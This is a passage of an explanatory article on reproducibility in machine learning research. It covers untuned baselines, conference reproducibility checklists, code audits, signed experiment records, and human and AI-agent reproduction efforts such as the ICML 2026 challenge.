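Giving every optimizer the same settings can also make a comparison unfair. Weight decay, for example, controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. The best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value handicaps at least one of them. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer separately, varying one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that clearly helped, until nothing improved.

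To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the amount of training text, L is the final error, and α, B and β are constants for a given model size. If a new optimizer reaches some error with 10 billion tokens, and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, which adjust whole matrices of weights together instead of one weight at a time, were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to half a billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. They also need up to 10% more computation per step, which could cancel most of the gain at that size. On ten standard tests, the largest model averaged 67.0% when trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, and 67.2% with AdamW.

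The paper that introduced Soap, another of these optimizers, compared it with a separately tuned AdamW. It reported a 1.4-times speedup, one of the smallest claims in the literature and the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This supports the view that poor tuning produced the larger claims.

Even careful benchmarks can disagree, though. According to Wen and colleagues, another group ranked Muon below two relatives of AdamW, but in the Wen group's setting Muon beat them or would be expected to. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since the other group's main experiments processed at most 100,000 tokens per step and theirs at least 400,000. Both rankings hold, but each only for a certain way of training.

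### Starting scores that were too low

When researchers train an existing language model further, the baseline is the same model before that training. They don't have to tune it, but they must measure it correctly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning by comparing each paper's baseline scores with those from the model's developers or from the standardized tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues.

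Most of the seven papers reported a starting score much lower than the better measurement. In several, even the score after training was below it. Chandak and colleagues suspect mundane causes, such as prompts in the wrong format, unsuitable sampling temperatures, limits on answer length, and programs that failed to recognise correct answers. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model to cope with the test format, which a better prompt would have done without training.

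One of the seven was the paper on random rewards. Its baseline MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about 49%, while other groups measured about 64% for the same model. Against the higher baseline, the 21.4-point gain from random rewards would shrink to about 6 points.

However, that subtraction mixes two test procedures. If the better procedure would also have added 15 points to the trained model, the gain would still be 21.4. To find out, someone would have to test both models the same way, and most authors had not released their trained models. The audit therefore shows that the papers' evidence was too weak to establish their gains, not that the gains were zero. In Wu and colleagues' prompt-format experiments, training mostly restored a score the model already had, which makes the sceptical reading more likely for this model.

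### Baselines below their own published scores

The audits so far relied on experts reading papers or repeating experiments. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from the tables in 885 peer-reviewed papers. Graph machine learning deals with linked items, such as web pages or the atoms in a molecule.

Ritzert compared each result with scores reported in earlier papers. In 67.1% of the papers studied, at least one baseline score was significantly worse than one already published for the same method on the same dataset. Authors had either copied the lower score or measured it themselves.

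This figure probably overstates how widespread the problem is. A paper counts if even one entry in its tables is too low, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of tests. Suppose a paper lists 30 baseline results that are all as good as the published ones, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse. If the tests are independent, at least one result will look significantly worse in 53% of such papers. Comparing each result with the best earlier score rather than a typical one raises that chance further. Some of the scores being compared may also come from different test procedures.

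Counting single results avoids part of this problem. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were below a better published score, and the share was lower on the others. Ritzert also calculated how much of the gap between a baseline and the dataset's record the better score would close. If a table gives a baseline 80%, another paper got 84% with it, and the record is 88%, the better score closes half the gap. In 38.5% of cases, it closed at least half. The error in those cases could be large or trivial, depending on how far the baseline was from the record.

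Some papers also left out the most informative baseline, a simple network that ignores the links between items. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, a small dataset of university web pages, every graph method scored lower than the best published result for such a network. Those papers can't show that their methods learn anything useful from the links. Yet the group of old datasets that includes Cornell has become more popular. In 2025, 42.4% of the conference papers that used any of five major groups of datasets used this group.

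### Cost, default settings and gains that survive

Thorough tuning takes so much compute that few university groups could publish if they had to run 1,500 trials per baseline. But a fair comparison depends more on equal tuning than on exhaustive tuning, and ten trials per method can support a claim about performance after ten trials. Expected validation performance requires no extra training, since it is calculated from trials already run. Researchers can also save compute by tuning on small models. Wen and colleagues identified the few hyperparameters whose best values change with model size and predicted those values for a larger model. In a check with AdamW, the predicted settings gave an error within 0.003 of a full search's.

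Unequal tuning budgets can be acceptable if the baseline has the larger one. If a new model tuned for 50 trials beats an LSTM tuned for 1,500, more tuning of the new model won't reverse the result. If the new model loses, the reason could be either the model itself or its smaller budget.

Another defence of using default settings for baselines is that they reflect practice, because many users never tune anything. Those users can get much worse results. When Melis and colleagues ran an LSTM on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 76.3, compared with 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2 itself. Someone who won't tune needs to know the higher figure. But then the new method must also run with settings chosen for other datasets, and in most papers the researchers have tuned it to the datasets they report.

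Lucic and colleagues chose narrow hyperparameter ranges for each GAN variant on Fashion-MNIST, then searched only those ranges on the other datasets. The ranges carried over well for the original GAN but less well for WGAN. WGAN may therefore be the better choice for people who can tune it on their own data, and the original GAN for people who can't.

Some gains remain when the baseline is strong. Three of the ten neural solvers that McGreivy and Hakim retested kept an advantage, and two of those were still seven times as fast as the baseline. The new optimizers are faster than a well-tuned AdamW on small models, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, used a variant of Muon, one of these optimizers. When a paper uses a weak baseline, the comparison is therefore worth repeating with a stronger one, because the new method may still be better.

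### Fixed budgets and shared leaderboards

The most direct remedy for unequal tuning is to give every method the same number of trials, with hyperparameter settings drawn at random from ranges that the researchers announce in advance. This would have prevented the 2.2-point lead in the example where one method got 50 trials and the other got 5.

Giving two methods the same number of trials does not always mean putting equal effort into tuning them. Researchers know from years of experience which settings work well for a popular method, so they can search narrow ranges, while a new method needs a wider search. A method with many hyperparameters also needs more trials than one with few, but Lucic and colleagues consider this disadvantage fair because users face the same difficulty. One trial can also take 25 times as long as another, as with the film reviews. Card and colleagues doubt that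 any simple rule makes a comparison fair, and ask authors to report the search ranges, number of trials and computing time so that readers can judge.

McGreivy and Hakim propose letting journals accept a paper before its authors run the experiments. Reviewers could then insist on a strong baseline before anyone knows the results. They also suggest that authors explain in a separate paragraph why their baseline is strong, and that reviewers reject papers for unfair comparisons but not for failing to beat the baseline.

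Shared leaderboards address outdated baselines and copied scores. Armstrong and colleagues set up a public database of scores for search systems in 2009, but Lin could still easily find weak baselines nine years later, so making the scores available was not enough. Lin therefore proposes a leaderboard that runs the submitted programs itself. In graph learning, Ritzert found fewer understated baselines on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose organisers maintain a leaderboard by hand, than on most other datasets. This may be because authors can easily look up the right score, but the benchmark is also newer and has stricter rules.

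A leaderboard usually shows only test scores, not how much tuning each entry needed, and it encourages researchers to keep checking the test set. It also can't correct a baseline that nobody has tuned properly. Several groups compared their optimizers with AdamW set to the same poor learning rate, and a leaderboard would have listed the resulting score as AdamW's best until someone tried a higher rate.

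## Reproducibility checklists and what they changed

A leaderboard shows a method's score but not how many runs or settings its authors tried. Conferences have used reproducibility checklists to try to get such details into papers. On these forms, authors state whether their paper reports what others need to repeat the work. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, added a checklist to its review process in 2019. It also introduced a policy on sharing code and held a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Joelle Pineau and colleagues describe all three in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*.

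### The 2019 code policy and checklist

Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected authors to share code for papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, but it did not enforce this. Authors had until October, five months after submission, so reviewers often had to judge a paper without its code. Authors could leave out confidential data and commercial libraries. They could also share a rewritten version of their program, so the public code was not necessarily the code that produced the published numbers.

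About 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission. By the final version, 74.4% of accepted papers had code, compared with less than half the year before, when NeurIPS merely allowed authors to include it. Reviewers confirmed the code for 71.5% of the submissions that claimed to have it. Some of the unconfirmed claims were probably false, but reviewers may also have missed some links.

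Of the 5,298 reviewers who said that a paper came with code, fewer than half (2,255) looked at it, and 1,315 found it useful. But 3,881 reviewers without code wished they'd had it. Some researchers objected to the policy because shared code lets others repeat the authors' mistakes. Pineau and colleagues agree that writing new code from a paper is valuable, but say that verifying a result is much easier with the original code.

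The checklist had 17 items: three on models and algorithms, three on theoretical claims and eleven on experiments. The items on experiments included how authors split their data, which hyperparameters they considered and how they chose among them, the exact number of runs, the error bars and the computers used. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" at submission and again with the final version.

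Authors claimed to have clearly described the algorithm or model in 97% of submissions, described how they ran the experiments in 89%, and clearly defined the reported measures in 87%. They marked error bars "not applicable" for 36%. For at least 25% of submissions, then, they must have claimed to describe how they ran experiments and still marked error bars "not applicable".

When NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the paper, 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, but this may only mean that careful authors write better papers and fill in forms more accurately. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that any part of the reproducibility programme improved the papers.

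### What happens if authors answer "no"

The checklist is still compulsory, and NeurIPS (2026) warns in its paper template that it will reject any paper that lacks one without reviewing it. The questions now also cover ethics and effects on society, and authors must state whether their main claims match their results and whether they discuss limitations. Authors must also judge whether the paper discloses everything others need to reproduce its main results, rather than only tick off details. They justify each answer in a sentence or two, and NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the paper so that later readers can check it too.

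Answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not a reason for rejection. The template lists excessive computation as an acceptable reason for omitting error bars. Reviewers may not reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. NeurIPS (2026) also tells reviewers in its handbook to reward authors for being open about limitations. But according to the template, reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to the general question about reproducibility if the paper contains experiments.

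This leniency is meant to encourage honest answers. If a "no" meant rejection, many authors would answer "yes" whatever their paper contained. But it also means that authors who would rather not share code or train more than once can say so and still get their paper accepted.

In 2026, "N/A" can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, a change that makes the answers harder to interpret. A paper may have a good reason to leave out error bars if the question does not apply, but leaving them out is a gap if the information is not available. Only the written justification shows which meaning the authors intended.

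### Which failures a checklist can catch

A checklist works best when authors know a detail but have forgotten to report it, and it does much less for errors they haven't noticed. In the sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 described earlier, only 10% gave the number of hyperparameter trials. Most authors could probably have found that number in their records, so a reminder can fix this kind of omission.

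| Problem | What a checklist can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky seeds | The paper does not give the number of runs | Runs that the authors made and left out |
| Unclear uncertainty | The paper has no error bars or does not define them | Error bars that cover the test questions but not the training runs |
| Unequal tuning | The paper does not give the search ranges | A much longer search for the new method than for the baseline |
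| Leakage | The paper does not explain how the authors split the data | Feature selection before the split, by authors who see nothing wrong with it |
| Weak baseline | Little, unless a question covers the choice of baseline | An outdated or badly tuned baseline |

None of the 17 items on the 2019 checklist concerned the choice of baseline. The earlier example paper, which detects high blood pressure using a column of blood-pressure drugs and compares its model with an untuned older method, could describe its data, split, settings, runs and error bars in full. "Yes" would then be a truthful answer to all eleven items on experiments, but the result would still be wrong.

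### Forms aimed at leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan, who collected reviews of leakage in 30 fields, proposed model info sheets to address it. Instead of ticking a box, researchers have to argue that their study is free of leakage. They explain why the training and test data are separate at every step, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test data represent the population they make claims about.

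The blood-pressure paper would have to explain why the drug column is a legitimate feature. The researchers might notice the mistake while writing the explanation. If they didn't, a reviewer with medical knowledge would have a specific statement to dispute. The sheet is less useful for catching programming errors. A researcher who wrongly believes that the code splits the data before filling in missing values will say so on the sheet, and a reviewer would need the code to discover the error.

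REFORMS, from 2024, is a longer checklist for studies that use machine learning to answer scientific questions. Kapoor and 18 other researchers from computer science, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on its 32 items, which cover leakage, evaluation design and the reporting of uncertainty. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) consider it more comprehensive than any earlier checklist but object that it still relies on self-reporting. Someone who invented their results could complete it as easily as an honest researcher. That is true, but most of the leaks described earlier look like honest mistakes, and a detailed form may help with those.

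### Answers from 10,405 language-processing papers

Natural language processing (NLP) conferences introduced their own checklist in 2020. It originated in *Show Your Work*, the paper on tuning budgets, and has items for the number of hyperparameter trials and the validation score corresponding to each test score. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

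To see whether reporting had improved, researchers compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, which another group had checked by hand for ten of the same details. Eight of the ten were reported more often after the checklist was introduced.

This is weak evidence of an effect, because the later figures are authors' own claims. At NeurIPS, reviewers could confirm only 71.5% of the claims about code. If the same were true of another item, a claimed rate of 70% would correspond to a confirmed rate of 50%, and an apparent rise from 50% to 70% would disappear. On the other hand, the 2018 sample may be too favourable, since it contained only papers with experiments. It also had only 50 papers, so each of its percentages has a margin of error of up to 14 points. A single measurement before the checklist can't show whether reporting was already improving.

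The answers hardly changed across the four conferences. Among items whose wording stayed the same, none differed by more than 6.6 points between any two conferences. Magnusson and colleagues describe this as stagnation, although one year is a short time in which to expect progress.

Submissions with more "yes" answers generally had a higher acceptance rate, but those with "yes" to every item fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors clicked through the required form without considering each item. The lower acceptance rate also suggests that reviewers judged the papers rather than counting "yes" answers.

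The answers did reveal gaps. Among submissions that had collected new data, 14.1%, or 650 papers, did not describe the collection process. Authors claimed to link to their code in only 45.9% of submissions, and some answered "yes" because they planned to release it later. Reviewers rated submissions with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet the acceptance rate was almost the same with and without code, so authors had little to gain from preparing it before the deadline.

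Reviewers liked this checklist better than the one at NeurIPS, though the two surveys offered different answer choices. About 77% called it somewhat or very useful.

### Five conferences before and after their checklists

Coakley and colleagues examined the papers themselves instead of relying on authors' own answers. They used a language model to read 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, published between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 52,328 papers with experiments, the model recorded which of seven kinds of information the text contained. On 160 papers labelled by hand by the researchers, the model was right 80% of the time for the experiment setup and 87.5% to 97.5% for the other six kinds.

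Documentation improved over the decade. The share of papers with public code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. To find out whether checklists had contributed, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to each conference's yearly percentages before its checklist and another to those afterwards. They compared the slopes, in percentage points per year, and counted a steeper rise or a gentler decline after the checklist as evidence in its favour. The table gives the slopes for NeurIPS and the number of conferences where the trend improved.

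| Information in the paper | NeurIPS, 2014–2018 | NeurIPS, 2019–2024 | Conferences with a better trend after the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | −0.9 | +0.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Public code | +5.0 | +4.9 | 1 of 5 |
| Public datasets | +2.8 | +1.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Data splits | +0.3 | +2.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Hardware | +0.8 | +11.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | +1.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Experiment setup | −0.8 | +3.1 | 1 of 5 |

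Trends improved in 15 of the 35 comparisons. If checklists had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would improve 84% of the time (p = 0.84). Significance at the 5% level would have required at least 23. Coakley and colleagues conclude that they have no statistical evidence that checklists sped up the improvement.

#### What the slope test can miss

The test is a poor way to detect a sudden improvement. Suppose 40%, 42% and 44% of papers report some detail in the three years before a checklist. The checklist raises the share to 60% in its first year, and the share then grows to 61% and 62%. The slope has fallen from 2 points a year to 1, so the checklist fails the test, even though reporting is well above the old trend.

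A similar problem arises when most papers already report a detail. By 2024, 91% of papers used public datasets, so that share could hardly keep rising as fast as before. The periods after the checklists are also short. ICML introduced its form in 2023, so its second line is fitted to only two points, and ICLR's to three.

Some of the comparisons don't test a checklist. ICLR only invited authors to add an optional statement, and nine of the 35 comparisons involve information that the conference's form or guideline did not cover. Leaving out those nine hardly changes the result, since trends improved in 12 of the remaining 26. A harder problem is that many researchers submit to several of these conferences. If someone learned to report hardware for NeurIPS in 2019 and did the same at ICML in 2020, the improvement would count toward the trend before ICML's checklist.

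NeurIPS probably provides the best test because it was the first of the five to introduce a checklist and has six years of data since. Five of its seven trends improved. At least five would improve by chance about 23% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the checklist had an effect.

#### Hardware and code

The evidence for an effect is strongest for hardware reporting. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that described their hardware had been growing by less than a point a year, then grew by almost 12. Growing interest in the cost of training could explain some of this, but it should have affected other conferences about as much, and at AAAI growth rose only from 1.1 to 1.9 points a year. A reminder should also work well for hardware, because authors know which computers they used and can quickly add a sentence about them.

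Sharing code takes much more work, and it was already spreading before any of these conferences had a checklist. Papers with both public code and public data began to outnumber papers with neither around 2017. At NeurIPS, code sharing grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before 2019 and 4.9 afterwards. Coakley and colleagues attribute this to a broader movement towards open science, which may also have led the conferences to introduce the checklists.

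This does not rule out an effect of the 2019 code policy. NeurIPS reported that the share of final papers with code rose from less than half to 74.4% in one year, and a comparison of slopes can miss such a jump. But ICML reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to submit code and considering it in its decisions, so a checklist was evidently not necessary to get most papers to include code.

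Neither Magnusson and colleagues nor Coakley and colleagues tested whether the papers' results hold up. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducible share of papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they calculated this from whether papers shared code and data, using success rates from a small replication study. A paper counts the same whether the program it links to is complete or incomplete.

### Checking the answers

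Reviewers rarely have time to compare a checklist with the paper, let alone with the code. NeurIPS 2024 therefore offered authors an optional language-model assistant that compared their submission with the conference's standards and showed the results only to them. The checklist had 15 questions at the time, according to *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues).

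The assistant checked authors' answers and explanations against the text of the paper but did not run any code. It could detect missing error bars when authors had answered "yes" to including them, but it could not detect invented ones. Authors could also game it. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, cite a test in which rewriting the explanations earned better ratings without any change to the papers. In 2024, this would have misled only the authors themselves, but it would matter more if reviewers relied on the ratings.

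#### An audit of 100 papers and their code

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl to check papers against their code (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). It uses a language model to search a paper's code for the evidence behind each claim. A second pass then tries to refute the problems found. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers that report experiments.

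The system retrieved code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of these as medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or a difference between what the paper described and what the code did, but others were bugs or serious errors of method. For just 8% of the papers, AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced.

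Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10.0% to be incorrect or trivial, so most of the 609 discrepancies are probably real. The check covers only problems AuditOwl reported, so it doesn't show how many AuditOwl missed. A discrepancy also doesn't mean that a result is false. If the script for one table is missing, the table may still be right, but nobody can confirm it by running the code.

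Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having public code if its text mentioned a link, and by that measure most papers now share code. The audit suggests that far fewer share complete code, with a script for every table and figure.

#### A form with consequences

Dong and colleagues tried a stricter procedure at STAI-X 2026, a small conference that published accepted papers only after their authors had resolved any problems with the code. For each table and figure, authors stated which command would reproduce it, how long that would take and how closely the numbers should match. They could declare a result only partly reproducible, or not reproducible, and explain why. An AI agent then ran or inspected the code for 133 tables and figures in 36 papers.

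The check failed for 85 of them, but in 68 of those cases the agent found no reason to ask the authors for anything. The full experiment might need confidential data, for example, or more computing time than the conference could provide. Human reviewers eventually approved 20 requests about ten papers. The authors responded with corrected code, missing files or explanations, and the reviewers closed all 20 cases, though some results remained unconfirmed.

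Dong and colleagues also repeated the audit of the ten papers with the forms left blank. The authors' answers affected which code the agent inspected and whether it requested corrections. Good answers can lead an auditor to the right script, but authors who know about a weak spot might use the same form to excuse it in advance.

Many conferences also have volunteer committees that check code, usually after a paper is accepted. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four computer-security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran successfully. Introducing such committees made no significant difference to either figure.

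### Signed records of experiments

Even working code does not prove that a paper's numbers came from running it. Authors can edit a table after the experiment, or invent one without running anything. Keita and Homan therefore argue that conferences should require experiment records that authors cannot alter.

K-Veritas is a tool that records a program's run so that later changes to the record can be detected. Authors put its name in front of the command that starts their program. While the program runs, the tool saves the output and measures processor, memory and graphics card activity every second. When the program ends, the tool computes a digest, a short code that would change if anyone altered any part of the record. An independent service signs the digest with a secret key, without seeing the data or the results. If an author later changes an accuracy of 81% to 84% in the record, the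 signature no longer matches.

Such a record could also expose selective reporting. If authors train a model five times and publish only the best result, the record lists all five runs, including any that failed. But the tool records only the runs made with it, so authors could try five seeds without it and then use it to rerun only the best one. If the program is deterministic, they will get the same high score and a valid record of a single run.

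The tool can flag a program that prints impressive numbers without doing much computation, but it can't stop someone who alters the operating system to report false measurements. Keita and Homan respond that the tool would at least make fabrication harder, since faking results now takes only a text editor.

The proposal for signed records addresses fabrication and altered numbers, but most failures in this field are of other kinds. A signed record, like a successful rerun, is no evidence that an experiment was well designed.

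Keita and Homan say the extra work for authors would be small, about as much as adding a logging library. Companies may not want to reveal their hardware or methods, so the proposal includes a minimal version with only the final scores, times, software versions and seeds. The larger drawback is having to trust whoever runs the signing service. Anyone who stole its key could approve false results, and a single service could gain a lot of power over which research counts as legitimate. Keita and Homan suggest spreading the signing over several independent services and having an independent non-profit organisation maintain the standard. They would begin with a voluntary badge, and estimate that it would take three to eight years before conferences could require a record for every paper with experiments.

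## Reproducing published papers, by people and by AI agents

A checklist or a signed record can't show whether a result holds when someone else redoes the work. Researchers get little credit for redoing it, because a reproduction offers no new method or record score. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at the ICLR conference in 2018 to give them a reason to reproduce papers.

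### From a challenge to a conference track

In the challenge's early editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. The organisers recount the later history in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Reports first appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions of computational research. In 2023 the challenge moved to TMLR, a machine learning journal that reviews papers all year. The challenge held its first standalone conference at Princeton University in 2025, and its eighth edition is an official track at NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on December 6.

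*ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) describes the sixth edition of the challenge. Participants submitted 74 reports, down from 102 the year before, and 45 passed peer review. Most participants were students doing coursework. Participants could reuse the original code and test only some of a paper's claims, but the organisers encouraged them to do more than run the code. Awards were based partly on the depth of the experiments, any ablations, and results that went beyond the original paper. One of the two top awards went to Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes, who replicated several works on compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

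In 2026, a report must first pass TMLR's ordinary review and earn the journal's reproducibility certification. The MLRC committee then checks only whether it suits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations, partial confirmations and failures. It also invites studies that test a claim on new data or models, look for patterns across many papers, or evaluate tools for reproduction, including AI agents. The reports remain TMLR papers and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

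The organisers reject yes-or-no verdicts on papers. Suppose a paper claims that a method is faster and more accurate than its baseline. Another team might confirm the accuracy gain on English text but not on Finnish, and find the speed advantage on only one type of graphics processor. Calling the paper either "reproducible" or "not reproducible" would mislead someone who wants to use the method.

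The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) doesn't produce a reproduction rate, and its reports would be a poor basis for estimating one, because participants choose papers that interest them or look feasible, and reviewers select the reports for quality.

### 255 papers without the authors' code

Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing new code for their algorithms, and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. The work took about eight years and grew into a software library called JSAT. Raff's own account in The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, covers papers attempted up to 2017 and leaves out those where Raff had looked at released code or knew the authors personally.

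Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful reproduction. Papers were easier to reproduce if they stated their hyperparameters, were easy to read and had few equations per page. Papers with detailed pseudocode did no better than papers with none, apparently because clear prose describes a procedure just as well. Papers did worse if their pseudocode only listed steps and referred the reader to other sections for the details. Simplified example problems made no difference, which surprised Raff. In 26 separate tests at the 5% level, about one feature would look important by chance, so the weaker correlations may not hold for other sets of papers.

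The largest difference in reproduction rates was between papers whose authors answered Raff's emails and papers whose authors didn't. Raff emailed questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. Some of that gap may exist because authors with sound results and tidy records are more willing to answer. If all 22 reproductions depended on the replies, Raff would have reproduced only 55% of the 255 papers without them.

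Raff considers the overall rate a lower bound, because specialists could succeed where one person failed. For example, Raff couldn't reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers on the list, but doesn't conclude that those fields are unsound. Others suspect the rate is too high, because the papers were close to Raff's expertise and each implementation made the next one easier.

### How much shared code helps

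Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their released code. Whether a paper had released code was at best a weak indicator of Raff's success. This suggests that papers with code were not described much better than papers without it, but it does not show how much the code helps someone who runs it.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, using the original code. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22 and didn't contact the authors.

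| What the authors shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An experiment here is one method tested on one dataset, and it succeeded if it led to the same conclusion as the original paper. A paper counts as reproduced if every experiment the team completed succeeded, and as partly reproduced if only some did.

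Of the papers with code and data, 6 of 7 (86%) were at least partly reproduced, compared with 5 of 15 (33%) with data only. With so few papers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (42% to almost 100%, and 12% to 62%), and the difference isn't quite significant (p = 0.06 in Fisher's exact test). The difference is significant for full successes alone (5 of 7 against 1 of 15, p = 0.004). The benefit probably comes from having the code. If it came from more careful work by authors who share code, Raff should have found their papers easier to reimplement, but did not.

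A paper could count as a full or partial success even if the team repeated few of its experiments. Only one of the six fully reproduced papers had all its experiments repeated, and another qualified with one experiment out of ten. In one partial success, the team completed eight of the paper's 68 experiments, and only one of those eight succeeded.

Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that poor documentation of data matters more than poor documentation of code. In five papers the dataset found online didn't match the one described, and in four the authors didn't explain how they had split the data. None of these papers could be reproduced, even in part. By contrast, unclear code versions and unspecified seeds turned up only in successful reproductions. This doesn't show that they are harmless, because such problems can occur only in papers that share code, and six of those seven reproductions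 succeeded. The statistical model behind the conclusion used 20 types of problem to classify 22 papers, and its 91% accuracy was measured on the same papers it was fitted to.

Coakley and colleagues estimated the reproducible share in 2024 at 64%. Applying the rates of 86% and 33% to their counts of shared code and data gives the same figure, so their estimate for the whole field appears to rest on seven papers with code and fifteen without.

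### 2,226 papers in 19 days

People need weeks to read a paper, install old software and rerun experiments, but AI agents can now do much of this work. From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, ran an open challenge to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants and their coding agents submitted 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

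Each logbook recorded the commands, code and results for a paper's main claims. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* told agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper's authors had released nothing, and to run a full experiment where feasible. The language model GLM-5.2 then graded every claim. Under the published rules (Hugging Face, 2026), a full reproduction or refutation of a claim earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned none. Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full marks, unless the model was the paper's own contribution.

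The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These groups overlap, since one paper can have both a verified and a falsified claim. Abid also reports a total of 35,908 claims. That is about five per logbook, close to the average for the two leading participants, so the total probably includes each claim once for every logbook that tests it.

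Some of the reported errors were real. The participants found a flaw in a theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections, but reviewers disproved some of the claimed refutations.

Many attempts were shallow. The participant in first place submitted 363 logbooks, about 19 a day. Another participant, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, chose a paper on PipeSD, a system that runs language models more efficiently by dividing the work between a local device and the cloud. The logbook records that a small Claude model solved seven of ten mathematics problems, with two attempts at each. JIghomena expected four points at toy scale, but the experiment doesn't involve PipeSD,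 so it provides no evidence about the paper.

### One claim with both verdicts

ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, posted about the result. In reply, a commenter analyzed the published verdicts and found 405 claims, from 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Other participants had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified.

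One of these was Corollary 5.6 in a theoretical paper, which concerns a "balanced point" of a function for a range of values of a parameter α, including the endpoint 2/3. The corollary is false if the balanced point is a local maximum for any α in that range.

ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 widths. The curvature was negative every time, so the balanced point was a local maximum, and the judge marked the claim as falsified. A second participant, AceVikings, tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 with three widths, and the corollary held in all these cases. It appeared to fail at 0.66, but AceVikings attributed this to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as verified.

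Both verdicts match the evidence in their logbooks, but the evidence isn't equally strong, because one counterexample disproves a statement about every α in a range, while four successful values can't prove it. If the curvature calculation is correct, the corollary is false as written. It may still hold for smaller α, and changing "at most 2/3" to "less than 2/3" might fix it. The failure at 0.66 is a reason to check values just below 2/3 before accepting that fix.

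The commenter concluded that each verdict applies to a logbook, not to the paper. The judge assessed each logbook separately, so it never had to weigh the endpoint against the values inside the range. A verdict on the corollary requires reading the two logbooks together.

### The most selective papers at ICML

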